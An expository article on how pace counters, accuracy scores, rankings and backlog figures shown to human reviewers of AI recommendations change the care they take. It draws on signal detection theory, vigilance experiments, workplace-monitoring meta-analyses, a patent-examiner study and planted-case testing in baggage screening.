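# How performance figures shown to human overseers of AI systems change their behaviour

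## The figures an overseer sees and the terms needed to study them

Human oversight of an AI system means watching what the system produces and stepping in when something is wrong. An overseer is the person who checks, approves, corrects or can stop what an automated system does. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using AI for a specific task, and they judge its success by how much it reduces the likelihood or severity of harm. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), likewise calls oversight "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Prevented harm is much harder to count than cases closed, minutes per case or corrections made. Employers sometimes show overseers these easier counts, which can change how they work.

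A fictional reviewer at a health insurer uses an AI system that reads each claim and recommends payment or denial. She approves the recommendation or changes it. The top of her screen shows that she has cleared 143 claims this morning, has 212 waiting, averages 41 seconds per claim and ranks ninth of 24 in her team. The system's confidence in its recommendation, 93%, appears next to the open claim, and the vendor's banner gives the system's accuracy as 95%. A weekly summary shows that she changed 2% of its recommendations. Real dashboards for medical directors at the US insurer Cigna also showed a pace figure in early 2022, according to a news investigation republished by PNHP, a physicians' organisation.

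### What the numbers describe

The cleared count, the backlog, the seconds per claim and the rank describe the reviewer, the 93% and the 95% describe the machine, and the share of recommendations she changed describes the two together. *Evaluation Criteria for Human-Automation Performance Metrics* (Donmez, Pina and Cummings, 2008) sorts measures in roughly the same way, with separate classes for the automation's behaviour, the human's behaviour and the collaboration between them. It also includes overall mission success and prior states such as workload. The scheme was meant to help experimenters choose what to measure, which is a separate question from how an operator reacts to seeing the measure.

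A throughput figure is any displayed count or rate of finished cases, including time per case and backlog. Software can log it automatically. An accuracy score is harder to produce because somebody has to know the right answer, and a wrong denial may be discovered only if the patient appeals. To measure accuracy, a manager can use a planted case, which is a test case with a known answer mixed unannounced into real work. A reviewer's rank depends on her colleagues' results as well as her own, so it can fall even if she changes nothing about her work.

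A confidence figure is the displayed probability that a system's output on one case is right, while stated accuracy is a single number for the share of all cases it gets right. Confidence figures are calibrated when they match the record, so that about 93 in 100 claims marked 93% turn out right. A system that is right on 95 of 100 claims and displays 95% on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence figures don't help the reviewer find the five errors. Research on trust uses the word differently. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) uses "trust calibration" to mean that a person's trust matches what the system can do.

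The override rate is the share of machine outputs that the overseer changes or rejects, and the agreement rate is the remainder. If using the AI is optional, an employer may also count how often the overseer uses it. These figures are ambiguous, since an override rate of 2% could come from an excellent machine or from a reviewer who reads nothing. Von Davier, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)*, describe a dashboard at the language-test company Duolingo, where people review AI-written test questions. They treat heavy editing and frequent rejection as a possible sign of weaknesses in the question generator, and suggest that a reviewer who passes everything may need more training.

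### Showing, recording and rewarding

An employer can show a figure to the overseer, record it so that a manager can see it, or reward it by making pay, promotion or discipline depend on it. People often confuse these three practices. An employer can show a reviewer her pace without recording it, or record it for years without showing it to her. Rewarding a figure requires recording it but not showing it, so a reviewer may first see hers at her annual appraisal.

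The Duolingo dashboard is an example of recording. Von Davier and colleagues list review speed per week, month or year, agreement between reviewers, and accuracy on known-answer questions in the review queue as information for the experts who monitor the test's quality. At Cigna, the role of the pace figure is disputed. Managed Healthcare Executive reported a former medical director's claim that speed counted toward raises and bonuses, while the company says the scores did not track individual doctors.

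Each of these practices affects the overseer differently, so a study of one does not settle the others. When she merely sees a figure, she can learn from it, compare it with yesterday's, or infer what her employer cares about. A record can affect her only through what she knows or suspects of it. A bonus changes what each decision is worth to her. If an experiment shows participants a running count, also pays them per case, and finds more errors, the pay may account for the whole increase. If another experiment shows the count without any pay attached and finds no effect, the result offers little reassurance to an employer who dismisses the slowest tenth of the team, because the participants had nothing to lose. The effect of display alone is also hard to isolate in an office where bonuses exist, since people there may take any number on the screen as a clue to next year's pay, whatever the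 manager tells them.

Most published warnings are not very specific. Gaube and colleagues say productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI outputs can undermine oversight. Their claim does not cover an on-screen counter with no target or reward attached. Whether such a counter has the same effect would need to be tested separately.

### Hits, misses and the decision threshold

Judging whether a figure makes oversight better or worse requires a way to score oversight. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory, a framework for decisions based on noisy evidence. It measures separately how well a person can distinguish two states of the world and how readily they declare one of them.

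The claims reviewer is trying to detect wrong recommendations. She scores a hit when she rejects a wrong recommendation, a miss (an escaped error) when she approves one, and a false alarm when she rejects a correct one. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same convention, but *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. Someone who accepts everything therefore has a perfect hit rate in *Beyond AI advice* and a hit rate of zero under the convention used here.

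Here are three invented reviewers, each with the same 100 recommendations, 5 of them wrong.

| | Ann | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits (machine wrong, reviewer rejects) | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Misses (machine wrong, reviewer approves) | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| False alarms (machine right, reviewer rejects) | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Correct approvals (machine right, reviewer approves) | 95 | 85 | 92 |
| Accuracy score | 95% | 89% | 95% |
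| Override rate | 0% | 14% | 6% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | undefined | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Ann opened none of the files, but her accuracy score is the same as Carla's and higher than Ben's. Carla caught three of the five errors, and Ben caught four.

Ben and Carla are equally good at telling wrong recommendations from right ones. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the usual measure of this ability, sensitivity, as d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. This is 0.84 + 1.25 for Ben and 0.25 + 1.86 for Carla, or about 2.1 for both. They differ in their decision threshold, the strength of evidence a reviewer requires before rejecting a recommendation, and Carla requires more than Ben. The common measure of the threshold is c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], where a lower value means a greater readiness to reject.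 It is 0.2 for Ben and 0.8 for Carla. A course on spotting bad recommendations should raise d′. A memo complaining about the number of overrides would more likely raise c. If Ben's threshold rose to Carla's, his accuracy score would increase by six points, but he would miss one more wrong recommendation.

Ann's d′ is undefined because zero has no z value. The standard correction replaces the zero with half a case, which would give Ann a d′ of about 1.3, a fairly good score even though she read nothing. Five errors are too few to measure anyone's performance. Researchers face the same problem. Donmez and colleagues point out that critical signals are so rare in most domains that an operator may never meet one in a whole career, so a realistic experiment cannot contain enough of them to analyse.

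Where ought the threshold to lie? That depends on how common errors are and on what each outcome is worth. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) attaches a value V to each of the four outcomes. In the standard model, the reviewer should reject once the evidence in front of her is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong recommendation as from a right one, with

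$$\beta = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{V(\text{correct approval}) - V(\text{false alarm})}{V(\text{hit}) - V(\text{miss})}$$

With 95 right and 5 wrong, the first fraction is 19. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, β is also 19, and a reviewer with Ben's sensitivity who follows the rule will catch about two of the five errors and almost never raise a false alarm. This also maximises her accuracy score, at about 96%. If a missed error is nineteen times as bad as a needless rejection, β drops to 1, and she should catch about four of the five errors but raise about fourteen false alarms. So an accuracy score that counts every decision equally favours a reviewer who lets most of the errors through, at least when errors are this rare. A bonus per case changes the values for the reviewer but not for the patient.

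The threshold can also shift while the ability to catch errors stays the same. Chen and colleagues had five language models, rather than people, audit restaurant recommendations, and varied how elaborately an accompanying text described the checks behind each one. On average, the models rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations at every level of detail. But in the most susceptible model, rejections of correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%. An accuracy score would have fallen without showing that error detection was intact.

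### Haste, automation bias and gaming

The speed-accuracy trade-off is the rise in errors when people spend less time on each decision. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, explains it with models in which a person gathers evidence bit by bit and stops once there is enough. Someone who stops earlier answers sooner but is more likely to be misled by chance variation in the evidence. In *Movement characteristics impact decision-making and vice versa*, a laboratory experiment on rapid choices with no machine to oversee, participants told to decide faster took a median of 1.0 seconds instead of 1.8, and their correct choices fell from 86% to 71%. Because of this trade-off, neither speed nor accuracy alone can measure ability, as *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* notes.

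An average time also hides how time was divided among claims. An average of forty seconds per claim may mean forty seconds on each, or eighty on every other claim and none on the rest. Heitz recounts an experiment by Swensson in which people sometimes guessed, but accuracy on a harder task still varied with time on the trials where they were not guessing. This is evidence against an earlier proposal that fast guesses mixed with careful decisions fully explain the speed-accuracy trade-off. Swensson used payoffs to make people hurry, and others have used deadlines, both of which differ from displaying a rate.

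Automation bias is following a machine's output without adequately checking it. It can lead to commission errors, in which people act on a wrong output, and omission errors, in which they fail to act because no alert came. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports both in an experiment with software that warns of prescribing mistakes. Prescribing errors fell by 58.8% when the software was correct and rose by 86.6% when it was wrong. When it failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than a control group working without the software.

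Researchers disagree about whether errors caused by overload count as automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) applies the term only where evidence against the machine was available. In the weak form of the bias the operator never looks at that evidence, and in the strong form the operator sees it and defers to the machine anyway. Under this definition, errors that come from an unreasonable workload can fall outside the concept. Romeo and Conti, however, list time pressure and cognitive overload among the conditions that make automation bias more likely. The difference matters for throughput figures. If a target leaves eight seconds to review a forty-page claim, Jovchevski and colleagues could decline to call the resulting errors automation bias, while Romeo and Conti would treat the target as a cause of it. The broader definition at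 the start of the previous paragraph covers both cases and leaves open who is to blame.

Metric gaming is improving a displayed figure in ways that do not serve, or that harm, what it was meant to measure. The claims reviewer games her throughput figure if she approves the last thirty claims of the day unopened to get past 400, or if she picks out the easy claims and leaves the hard ones to colleagues. She is not gaming the figure if the queue holds twice as many claims as anyone could read and she reads each one as well as the time allows, though her errors will still rise.

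It is also rational reliance, not gaming, if the reviewer has learned over months that the machine is dependable on routine dental claims, skims those, and spends the time saved on surgery claims. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) holds that a person should use a system's output as additional evidence, taking into account how often its positive outputs are true and how often they are false. The formula for β supports this. If the machine errs on one claim in 100 instead of five in 100, the first fraction rises from 19 to 99, and the reviewer should want much stronger evidence before overriding it.

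All of these habits can produce the same entry on a manager's dashboard, such as 41 seconds per claim and 2% overridden. Researchers can tell them apart by looking at what the behaviour varies with. Haste should vary with the length of the queue. Gaming should vary with the figure being tracked, and should fade or shift to another figure when the employer stops tracking it. Rational reliance should vary with the type of claim and the machine's record on it. The reviewer can follow that record only if she gets feedback on whether each decision was right, which is called knowledge of results. Without it, she cannot tell that the machine has become worse at dental claims.

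## How speed and throughput figures change the time given to each case

Most research on how people respond to throughput figures comes from jobs with no machine to supervise, done by mechanics, call-centre agents, hospital staff and patent examiners. Researchers have more often studied the effects of having more work, or less time for each task, than the effects of displaying figures. An employer therefore has to judge how far a number on a screen would have the same effect.

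### From the number to the shorter look

The reviewer's 41 seconds per claim means little to her until she can compare it with something, such as a target, last week's figure or a colleague's. If she learns that her team averages 35 seconds, she sees that she is six seconds slower. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) proposes a theory of feedback based on such comparisons. According to the theory, people compare their performance with a standard and try to close the gap, but because their attention is limited, they work on the gaps they are attending to and neglect the others. If the reviewer is thinking about her pace, she has less attention left for checking whether page 30 of the file contradicts the recommendation.

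She could gain six seconds without harming any patient by learning the software's shortcuts, pausing less between claims, or no longer rereading forms that never affect the decision. She could also spend less time examining each claim, which takes no skill and works immediately. Her screen will show the seconds she gained but not the errors she missed. If a quality figure changed as promptly as the pace figure, she would have a reason to stop speeding up at some point, though accuracy scores bring problems of their own, which the next section covers.

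This sequence can break at several points. A reviewer who is already faster than her team has no gap to close, and one with spare time can close it without reading less. Feedback would therefore be expected to have mixed effects, and it does. Kluger and DeNisi pooled 607 effects from 23,663 observations and found that feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, enough to move a worker from the 50th percentile to about the 66th. But more than a third of the interventions lowered performance. Sampling error could not explain this, and neither could whether the feedback was good or bad news. In a later summary, Kluger and DeNisi reported no evidence that information about failure and success differs in its average effect.

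The meta-analysis defines feedback as any information about how someone is doing at a task, so its average effect is not an estimate for pace counters. Each experimenter also chose how to score performance. A typist who speeds up and makes more mistakes has improved in a study that counts words and got worse in one that counts errors. The meta-analysis is good evidence that telling people how they are doing fairly often worsens their performance, but an insurer can't use it to predict whether showing "41 seconds" in the corner of the screen will help or hurt.

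### Monitoring and performance

Software that counts cases usually also reports the counts to a manager. Researchers call this electronic performance monitoring, the use of technology to observe, record and analyse information about how people do their jobs. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022) combined 94 samples with 23,461 people in all. It found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, but found that it increases stress. An earlier version of the analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, reported that workers had better attitudes where the monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. Monitoring without an explicit purpose brought no gain in performance.

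Carroll (2006), however, argued from an earlier meta-analysis that more monitoring goes with better performance. *The Invisible Eye* (Bhave, 2014), which followed workers over time, also found that task performance was better when less time passed between assessments. But that study measured performance by call quality, so it is less of a counterexample than it first appears. Frequent scoring may well keep quality up when agents know their calls are scored for it. Bhave's result is a correlation from the field, though, and it is weak evidence about agents whose screens show only calls per hour.

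An average effect of about zero could also come from large effects in opposite directions. Monitoring might make idle workers work and careful workers hurry, and a meta-analysis that combined the two groups would show little or no average effect. The increase in stress is harder to dismiss, and it matters to an employer even if output stays the same.

### Mechanics who could see their own time

Neither meta-analysis isolates the effect of showing a figure to the person it describes. Bernstein and Li (2026), in *The Performance Effects of Giving Front-Line Employees Direct Access to Performance Data*, came much closer with a field experiment at a large US gas utility. Sensors in the service mechanics' trucks, computers and handheld devices already tracked how the mechanics spent each day. The company and its employees had agreed on what counted as productive time, which earned revenue, and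 what counted as nonproductive time. A third category, support time, covered work that earned no revenue. Supervisors could see the daily figures and generally discussed them with their staff.

The researchers gave mechanics in four work centres direct access to the same figures, for themselves and their teammates, while seven other centres carried on as before. The company was recording everyone in both groups, so the experiment comes close to isolating the effect of displaying the figures. Mechanics in the other seven centres still heard about their figures from their supervisors, so the experiment doesn't show how displaying figures compares with giving mechanics no information about them.

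Nonproductive time fell by 11% of its earlier level, relative to the comparison group. Neither productive time nor support time clearly rose, and the freed time went largely to whatever was most convenient. Bernstein and Li had some reason to hope for a better result, since Kluger and DeNisi's theory predicts that performance improves when feedback directs attention to the task. One participant said the data led people to "conform, not excel", and a researcher working alongside the mechanics heard them talk much more about not wanting to stand out for nonproductive time than about raising their productive time.

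The effect was larger among mechanics who felt their supervisors gave them little support, and among those who worked more for external rewards than for the work itself. Bernstein and Li tested whether it was also larger among people who like to compare themselves with others, but the evidence was inconclusive.

If reviewers respond the same way, a pace figure would mostly affect the slow ones, who would try not to look slow. Some of them are slow because they read the whole file. We can't tell from the experiment whether they would start to skim, because it measured the type of time each mechanic logged, and a mechanic can cut nonproductive time without rushing repairs. The experiment also covered only eleven work centres. Even so, it is better evidence about displaying a figure on its own than anything in the larger literature on workload, and it suggests that the effect is modest and consists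 mainly of people avoiding a bad number.

### The length of the queue

A backlog figure gives the reviewer a different reason to hurry. Her 212 waiting claims belong to 212 people, and she may work faster for their sake even if nobody is judging her. *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety* (Kc and Terwiesch, 2009) reviews mathematical work on queues that supports this choice. If waiting has drawbacks and so does working faster, then under fairly general conditions the best working speed never falls as the queue gets longer, because extra speed shortens the wait for more people.

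People adjust their pace to queues they can see. Kc and Terwiesch describe laboratory experiments from the late 1990s in which Schultz and colleagues set up assembly lines where neighbouring workers could see the stock of unfinished items between them. Workers sped up or slowed down according to how much stock there was. They saw the stock itself rather than a figure, but a backlog figure on a dashboard gives much the same information.

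Kc and Terwiesch's own study, at a large US teaching hospital, examined workload and didn't vary what anyone could see. In one half, they analysed about 17,000 requests to move patients around the building. A dispatcher held the queue and handed each job to a free transporter, and an average trip took 13 minutes. When the share of transporters who were busy rose by 20%, trips took about 3% less time, a saving of roughly half a minute. After four hours of unusually heavy load, however, trips took longer. The hospital tracked the transporters' performance constantly, which gave them a reason to hurry, but it kept no record of patients taken to the wrong place. The researchers therefore couldn't check whether the faster trips came with more mistakes.

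The other half of the study covers about 3,000 heart and chest surgery patients and includes data on deaths. Stays averaged about 13 days, but were more than two days shorter when the unit's load was 10% higher. Faster work may explain some of this, but high load was also associated with early discharge, which was in turn associated with a small increase in deaths. Separately, patients who arrived after the unit had been 10% busier than normal for some time had about a 2% higher risk of dying. Stays also got longer after such periods, by almost six hours for each week spent 1% above the average load.

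A later hospital study, *Past the Point of Speeding Up*, found that as occupancy rose, patients' stays first lengthened, then shortened as staff sped up, then lengthened again once staff could no longer compensate by working harder. It estimated that calling in flexible staff at busy times could have saved the hospitals up to $138 million over 23 months.

The hospital studies establish that load itself changes how long people spend on each case, and that the increase in speed doesn't last. It is hard to say what displaying a backlog figure adds to this effect. A nurse on a full ward already knows that it is full, but a claims reviewer working from home can't see the workload, so the figure may be her only sign of it. Displaying it might then make her work faster than she otherwise would, or it might only repeat what her manager has already told her by email.

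### Patent examiners with fewer hours

The strongest evidence that less time produces worse decisions comes from the US Patent Office. An examiner there reads an application, searches for earlier inventions that resemble it, and grants or rejects it. The law presumes the application is good, so an examiner who can't state a reason for refusal has to grant the patent. Similarly, the claims reviewer will probably approve the machine's recommendation if she runs out of time before she finds anything wrong with it.

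*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) followed about 9,000 US patent examiners through more than a million applications and compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion. Each promotion to a higher grade cuts the hours an examiner may spend on an application by 10 to 15%. For applications on artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, an examiner at grade GS-7 gets 45.1 hours and an examiner at GS-14 gets 23.4. For simple tools, the figures are 19.7 and 10.2. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners should not be getting easier ones.

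Grant rates rose with every promotion. Compared with their own rates at GS-7, examiners granted 3.8 percentage points more of their applications at GS-9 and 18.6 points more at GS-14. Adjusting for years of experience reduced the total rise to 10.3 points. The Office granted 68% of all applications in the data.

Two other changes suggest why the grant rate rose. Examiners searched less, judging by the share of cited earlier work that they had found themselves, and they made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take the most time because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents. To test whether the higher grant rate was an improvement, with experienced examiners merely refusing fewer good applications, Frakes and Wasserman looked at the same inventors' applications in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices use similar standards and spend more on each application.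 The US patents that examiners granted after promotion were less likely to win approval there.

Promotion changes supervision and pay as well as the hours allowed for each case. The last two steps let an examiner sign off on some or all of her own decisions, and less supervision might make her more lenient. But grant rates also rose at the earlier steps, where sign-off authority didn't change. Higher pay doesn't explain the pattern either. Examiners get raises within a grade with no change in their hours per case, and grant rates fell over a long stay in the same grade. From her ninth year at GS-14, an examiner's grant rate was more than five percentage points lower than when she reached that grade.

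This evidence has two weaknesses. The comparison can separate the effect of promotion from that of experience only for examiners who stay in a grade for a while, and in the lower grades these are the ones promoted more slowly. Calling the extra patents mistakes also assumes that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly, which the European and Japanese results make plausible but do not prove.

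The study varied a time allowance and did not change any display. Examiners do have a throughput figure, however. According to Frakes and Wasserman's online appendix, they earn credits called "counts" when they issue a first decision letter and again when the application is finally allowed or abandoned. The Office checks their output every two weeks and at the end of each quarter, and they must meet workload goals to be promoted. So the Office recorded counts and tied them to rank throughout the period, while promotion changed the number of hours allowed for each count.

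This makes the evidence much more relevant to dashboards with case targets than to counters with no target and no consequences. In a working day of fixed length, a target for the number of cases also limits the average time per case. An insurer that requires 480 claims in eight hours allows an average of one minute per claim, so the patent results apply directly to that policy. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) applies the patent results to human review of AI output. Naito proposes that proper review is possible only while the number of items, multiplied by the time each one needs, fits into the time reviewers have. Beyond that point, they must skip some items or look less closely at all of them. Naito describes this constraint as an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions.

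### How quickly missed errors add up

The patent study measures what happened when examiners' hours fell by about half, but it has no general formula for other cuts. Search theory, which deals with looking for hidden targets, has a simple one. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, takes it from work that Koopman published in 1946 and applies it to checking a draft for errors. If an error is present, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

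$$s(V) = 1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$$

where κ is the mean time needed to find it. This is the exponential detection law. With a κ of one minute, a reviewer finds 63% of errors in the first minute. In the second minute she finds 63% of those that remain, which brings the total to 86%. Each further minute is worth less than the one before.

If a reviewer with a κ of one minute spends one minute on each case, she clears 480 cases in a 480-minute day. If 5% of those cases (24) are wrong, she misses a share e⁻¹ of the errors, or about 37%, which is about 8.8 errors. The table gives the same calculation for three speeds.

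| Minutes per case | Cases cleared | Wrong cases | Errors caught | Errors escaped | Escaped errors as a share of cases cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 240 | 12 | 10.4 | 1.6 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 480 | 24 | 15.2 | 8.8 | 1.8% |
| ½ | 960 | 48 | 18.9 | 29.1 | 3.0% |

When the reviewer goes from two minutes per case to half a minute, she clears four times as many cases and lets through about eighteen times as many errors. She also catches more errors, so a manager who looks at cases cleared and errors caught will see both figures rise and may conclude that she has become better at her job.

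Part of the increase in escaped errors comes from reviewing more cases, so this comparison holds the number of cases at 480. About 3.2 errors escape at two minutes per case, and about 8.8 at one minute. The slower pace takes 480 more minutes and prevents 5.6 errors, or about 86 minutes per error. Lijo calls this figure the break-even defect cost. If correcting a wrong decision takes more than 86 minutes, the faster pace wastes time overall, even though the reviewer spends less. For a cut from one minute to half a minute, the figure is about 42 minutes per error. How long a reviewer should spend on each case also depends on how often she should expect an error, which matters most when a machine's accuracy is displayed.

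The law rests on strong assumptions. Lijo's model allows at most one important error per draft, and the checker decides in advance how long to look and sticks to that time. The formula assumes that she searches steadily and gets no better idea of where the error is, so an error she hasn't yet found is as likely to turn up in the tenth minute as in the first. The worked example also assumes that opening a file and fixing an error take no time, that she never rejects a correct case, and that κ is the same for every claim and every hour of the day. Tired reviewers probably have a longer κ, which would make a fast day worse than the table shows.

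The number of escaped errors also depends on the shape of the curve. A reviewer may be unable to find anything in the first twenty seconds because she is still working out what the claim is about. Lijo tried other curves from the Weibull family, and one of them (shape 2) has this slow start. With the mean kept at one minute, it gives about 0.5 escaped errors at two minutes per case, 10.9 at one minute and 39 at half a minute, so shortening the time per case adds more escaped errors than in the table. Another curve (shape 0.5), which suits work where some errors are obvious and others are hard to find, gives 1.6, 5.8 and 18 at the same times.

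The best strategy for a reviewer who has to average forty seconds a claim can depend on which curve is right. Under the exponential law, skimming everything is better, because she misses 51% of errors if she spends forty seconds on every claim and 63% if she spends eighty seconds on every other claim and approves the rest without checking them. With the slow start, she misses 71% if she skims everything and 62% if she checks only half the claims, for eighty seconds each. An employer could find out which curve fits by giving reviewers randomly chosen time limits on cases with planted errors and counting the errors they catch at each limit.

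## How accuracy scores and rankings affect attention

An employer who worries that a pace figure makes reviewers hurry can add a second figure for how many errors they catch, which might draw their attention back to the file. But people also miss errors when nobody is rushing them. They get worse at noticing events when they have to wait a long time between them. Researchers have spent decades testing whether feedback on accuracy helps.

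### Long watches for rare events

Psychologists call the decline in detection during a monitoring task the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in 1948 with a laboratory task modelled on the work of wartime radar operators, who watched for enemy blips. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation* (2019), a survey of research on supervising machines, reports that his participants detected less as the task went on, despite instructions and motivation to do well.

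The claims reviewer's job differs from radar watching in ways that probably help her. She must act on every claim, while a radar operator does nothing until a blip appears. Her work also depends more on reasoning than on eyesight, and she can compare the recommendation with the file in front of her instead of holding a standard in memory. Diaz and Hancock (2025), in *Knowledge of Results (KR) and Vigilance*, note that researchers have linked improvement over time to tasks that require thought and show everything needed for the comparison at once. A decline in vigilance over time is a bigger worry for overseers who watch a machine act by itself and step in only when it fails.

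US Army experiments allow a rough comparison of accuracy feedback with other ways of keeping people alert. Bergum and Lehr (1963), in *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables*, tested about 600 National Guard trainees in 14 experiments. Each trainee sat in a soundproof booth and watched a ring of 20 red lamps light up one after another. The trainee pressed a button whenever a lamp failed to light, which in most of the experiments happened 6 to 24 times an hour.

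| What the researchers added | Effect on detections |
|---|---|
| A green light for each hit and a red light for each miss | Slightly better, but not significantly |
| Scores from a practice session, read aloud beforehand | Slightly better, but not significantly |
| 20 cents for each hit, minus 20 cents for each miss | Better for the first 20 minutes only |
| About four visits from a lieutenant colonel or master sergeant, who pointed out misses | Significantly better |
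| A ten-minute break after each half hour | Significantly better, with almost no decline |

The practice scores are the closest match to an accuracy figure on an office screen. A researcher read them from an official roster to four trainees at a time, so each trainee heard how the others had done, but even this made little difference. The weak result for the lights surprised Bergum and Lehr, because earlier studies had usually found a benefit. Each trainee had only 12 signals to catch in the hour with the lights, so a single miss lowered the score by eight percentage points. With so few signals and 20 people in a group, a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected.

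The visits combined a superior officer's presence with feedback on misses. The lights gave the same feedback and had little effect, so the officer's presence probably mattered more. In a second session without payment, the trainees who had earned money in the first at first did as well as the others, then significantly worse. An insurer that pays a bonus for accuracy and later withdraws it might therefore end up with less careful reviewers than if it had never paid one.

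### What people learn from feedback

Knowledge of results can help people by teaching them what an error looks like and by making them try harder. If it works by teaching, the benefit should depend on the information in the feedback.

In *Training for vigilance* (2006), Szalma, Hancock and colleagues tested how feedback affects attention in 110 students who monitored a simulated chemical process for half an hour. A four-sided figure appeared for half a second about 900 times, and its shape showed temperature, pressure and flow. About 60 of the figures signalled danger. A recorded voice told one group about their hits, a second about their misses, a third about their false alarms, and a fourth about all three. A comparison group heard only the word "saved" after each response.

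Students who got feedback on their hits, or on hits, misses and false alarms together, became better at telling dangerous shapes from safe ones. Feedback on misses alone or false alarms alone didn't help. Szalma and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Dittmar and colleagues in which feedback on hits helped and feedback on misses didn't, but feedback on false alarms helped too. Dittmar and colleagues explained that people who have just responded know which event the feedback refers to, while people told of a miss may never have noticed the event.

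This is awkward for employers, because they are most likely to hear about misses. For example, a patient appeals, the insurer reverses the decision, and the reviewer learns weeks later that she approved a wrong recommendation. To tell her about her hits, someone would have to confirm that the recommendations she rejected were wrong. The experiment may understate the value of feedback on misses in office work, though, because a reviewer can reopen the file and look for what she overlooked. Participants in the experiment could not look again, since each shape appeared for half a second and was gone when the voice announced the miss.

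Experiments with false feedback test the other explanation. In a 1963 experiment cited by Diaz and Hancock, Loeb and Schmidt gave people feedback unrelated to their performance, and it still helped to keep their responses from slowing down. People cannot learn what a signal looks like from such feedback, so at least part of the benefit must come from something else, most plausibly motivation, since people may try harder when they think someone is tracking their performance.

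False feedback doesn't always affect performance, however. Szalma and colleagues describe a later experiment by Helton and colleagues in which people were falsely told they were failing, and their performance didn't change significantly. This feedback came only at the end of a block of trials, while in many other experiments it follows every response. Loeb and Schmidt's result is also limited to the speed of responses, and a reviewer who responds quickly can still be wrong.

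If motivation explains part of the benefit, reviewers may become more accurate when the screen shows scores because they are trying harder, so a manager can't conclude that they have learned to recognise bad recommendations. The Army trainees' response to money suggests that extra effort can fade within half an hour. Reviewers who had learned something should keep doing better after the scores are removed.

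Diaz and Hancock tried to separate the two explanations. They analysed data from 119 students who watched two-digit numbers for 30 minutes and pressed a key when the digits were equal or differed by one. One group saw the words "Hit", "Miss" or "False Alarm" along with their response time in milliseconds. Another saw a smiling face after a hit and an angry one after an error. Two groups saw a neutral response, either a blank face or the word "Saved", and one saw nothing.

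Only the group with written feedback responded faster than the group with none, and no form of feedback improved accuracy. Diaz and Hancock conclude that feedback works mainly through information. Their experiment gives only limited support for this, because the written feedback also included a response time in milliseconds, and the improvement was in speed. As Diaz and Hancock suggest, the students may have used this figure to set themselves a target, which would make the effect partly motivational. The faces may also have been poor motivators, since students who saw them reported no more interest or effort than the rest. Detection improved during the half hour, so there was no decline for feedback to prevent.

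The wider literature also suggests that people improve at whatever the feedback measures. Diaz and Hancock report that a systematic review they did with a colleague found that accuracy feedback tends to make people more accurate but slower, while response-time feedback tends to make them faster but less accurate. An insurer that shows both figures therefore puts conflicting pressures on its reviewers, and the pace figure will often have the stronger effect because it changes with every claim.

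Even good feedback may not stop attention from declining over a long watch. *Multiple Monitors and Knowledge of Results in Vigilance* describes an experiment that combined feedback with working in pairs, because each had helped separately. Its subtitle, "The Decrement Still Wins", suggests that performance still declined over time with both in place.

### Planted cases in baggage screening

An employer needs cases whose answers it already knows to score accuracy promptly. Airports produce them with a well-developed system called threat image projection. Security officers look at X-ray images of luggage for hours and almost never see a weapon, so software adds pictures of weapons to the images. *Gamification in Automated Air Traffic Control* (Badea, de Rooij and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system works.

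1. The airport keeps a library of X-ray pictures of firearms and other prohibited items.
2. The software lays one of these pictures over the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. It varies how complicated the image is and how much the other contents hide the item, so some threats are much harder to see than others.
3. The officer examines the image without knowing whether any threat in it is real.
4. If the officer reports the threat, the system reveals that it was fictional.

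The message in step 4 gives feedback on a hit, which worked in both vigilance experiments. The airport can also use the records to assess each officer. A score based only on fictional threats would give full marks to an officer who reported every bag, so the airport also has to count false alarms on ordinary bags.

An insurer could do the same with old claims that experts have already settled. It would attach a wrong recommendation to some of them, put them in the reviewer's queue, and tell her the experts' answer as soon as she decided. The software would also have to keep these claims out of the payment system, so that no patient received a denial because of a test.

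According to research by Hofer and Schwaninger, cited by Badea and colleagues, detection improves when threats appear more often and come from a varied library. Part of this improvement could come from a lower decision threshold rather than greater skill. If the machine is wrong on one claim in 100 and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, β, the strength of evidence the reviewer should require before rejecting a recommendation, is 99. With Ben's sensitivity, she will catch about 13% of the errors. If the insurer adds four planted errors to every 100 real claims, and she can't tell them from real ones, β falls to about 20 and she will catch about 36% of the errors, including more of the real ones. She will also reject about seven in every thousand correct recommendations, up from fewer than one.

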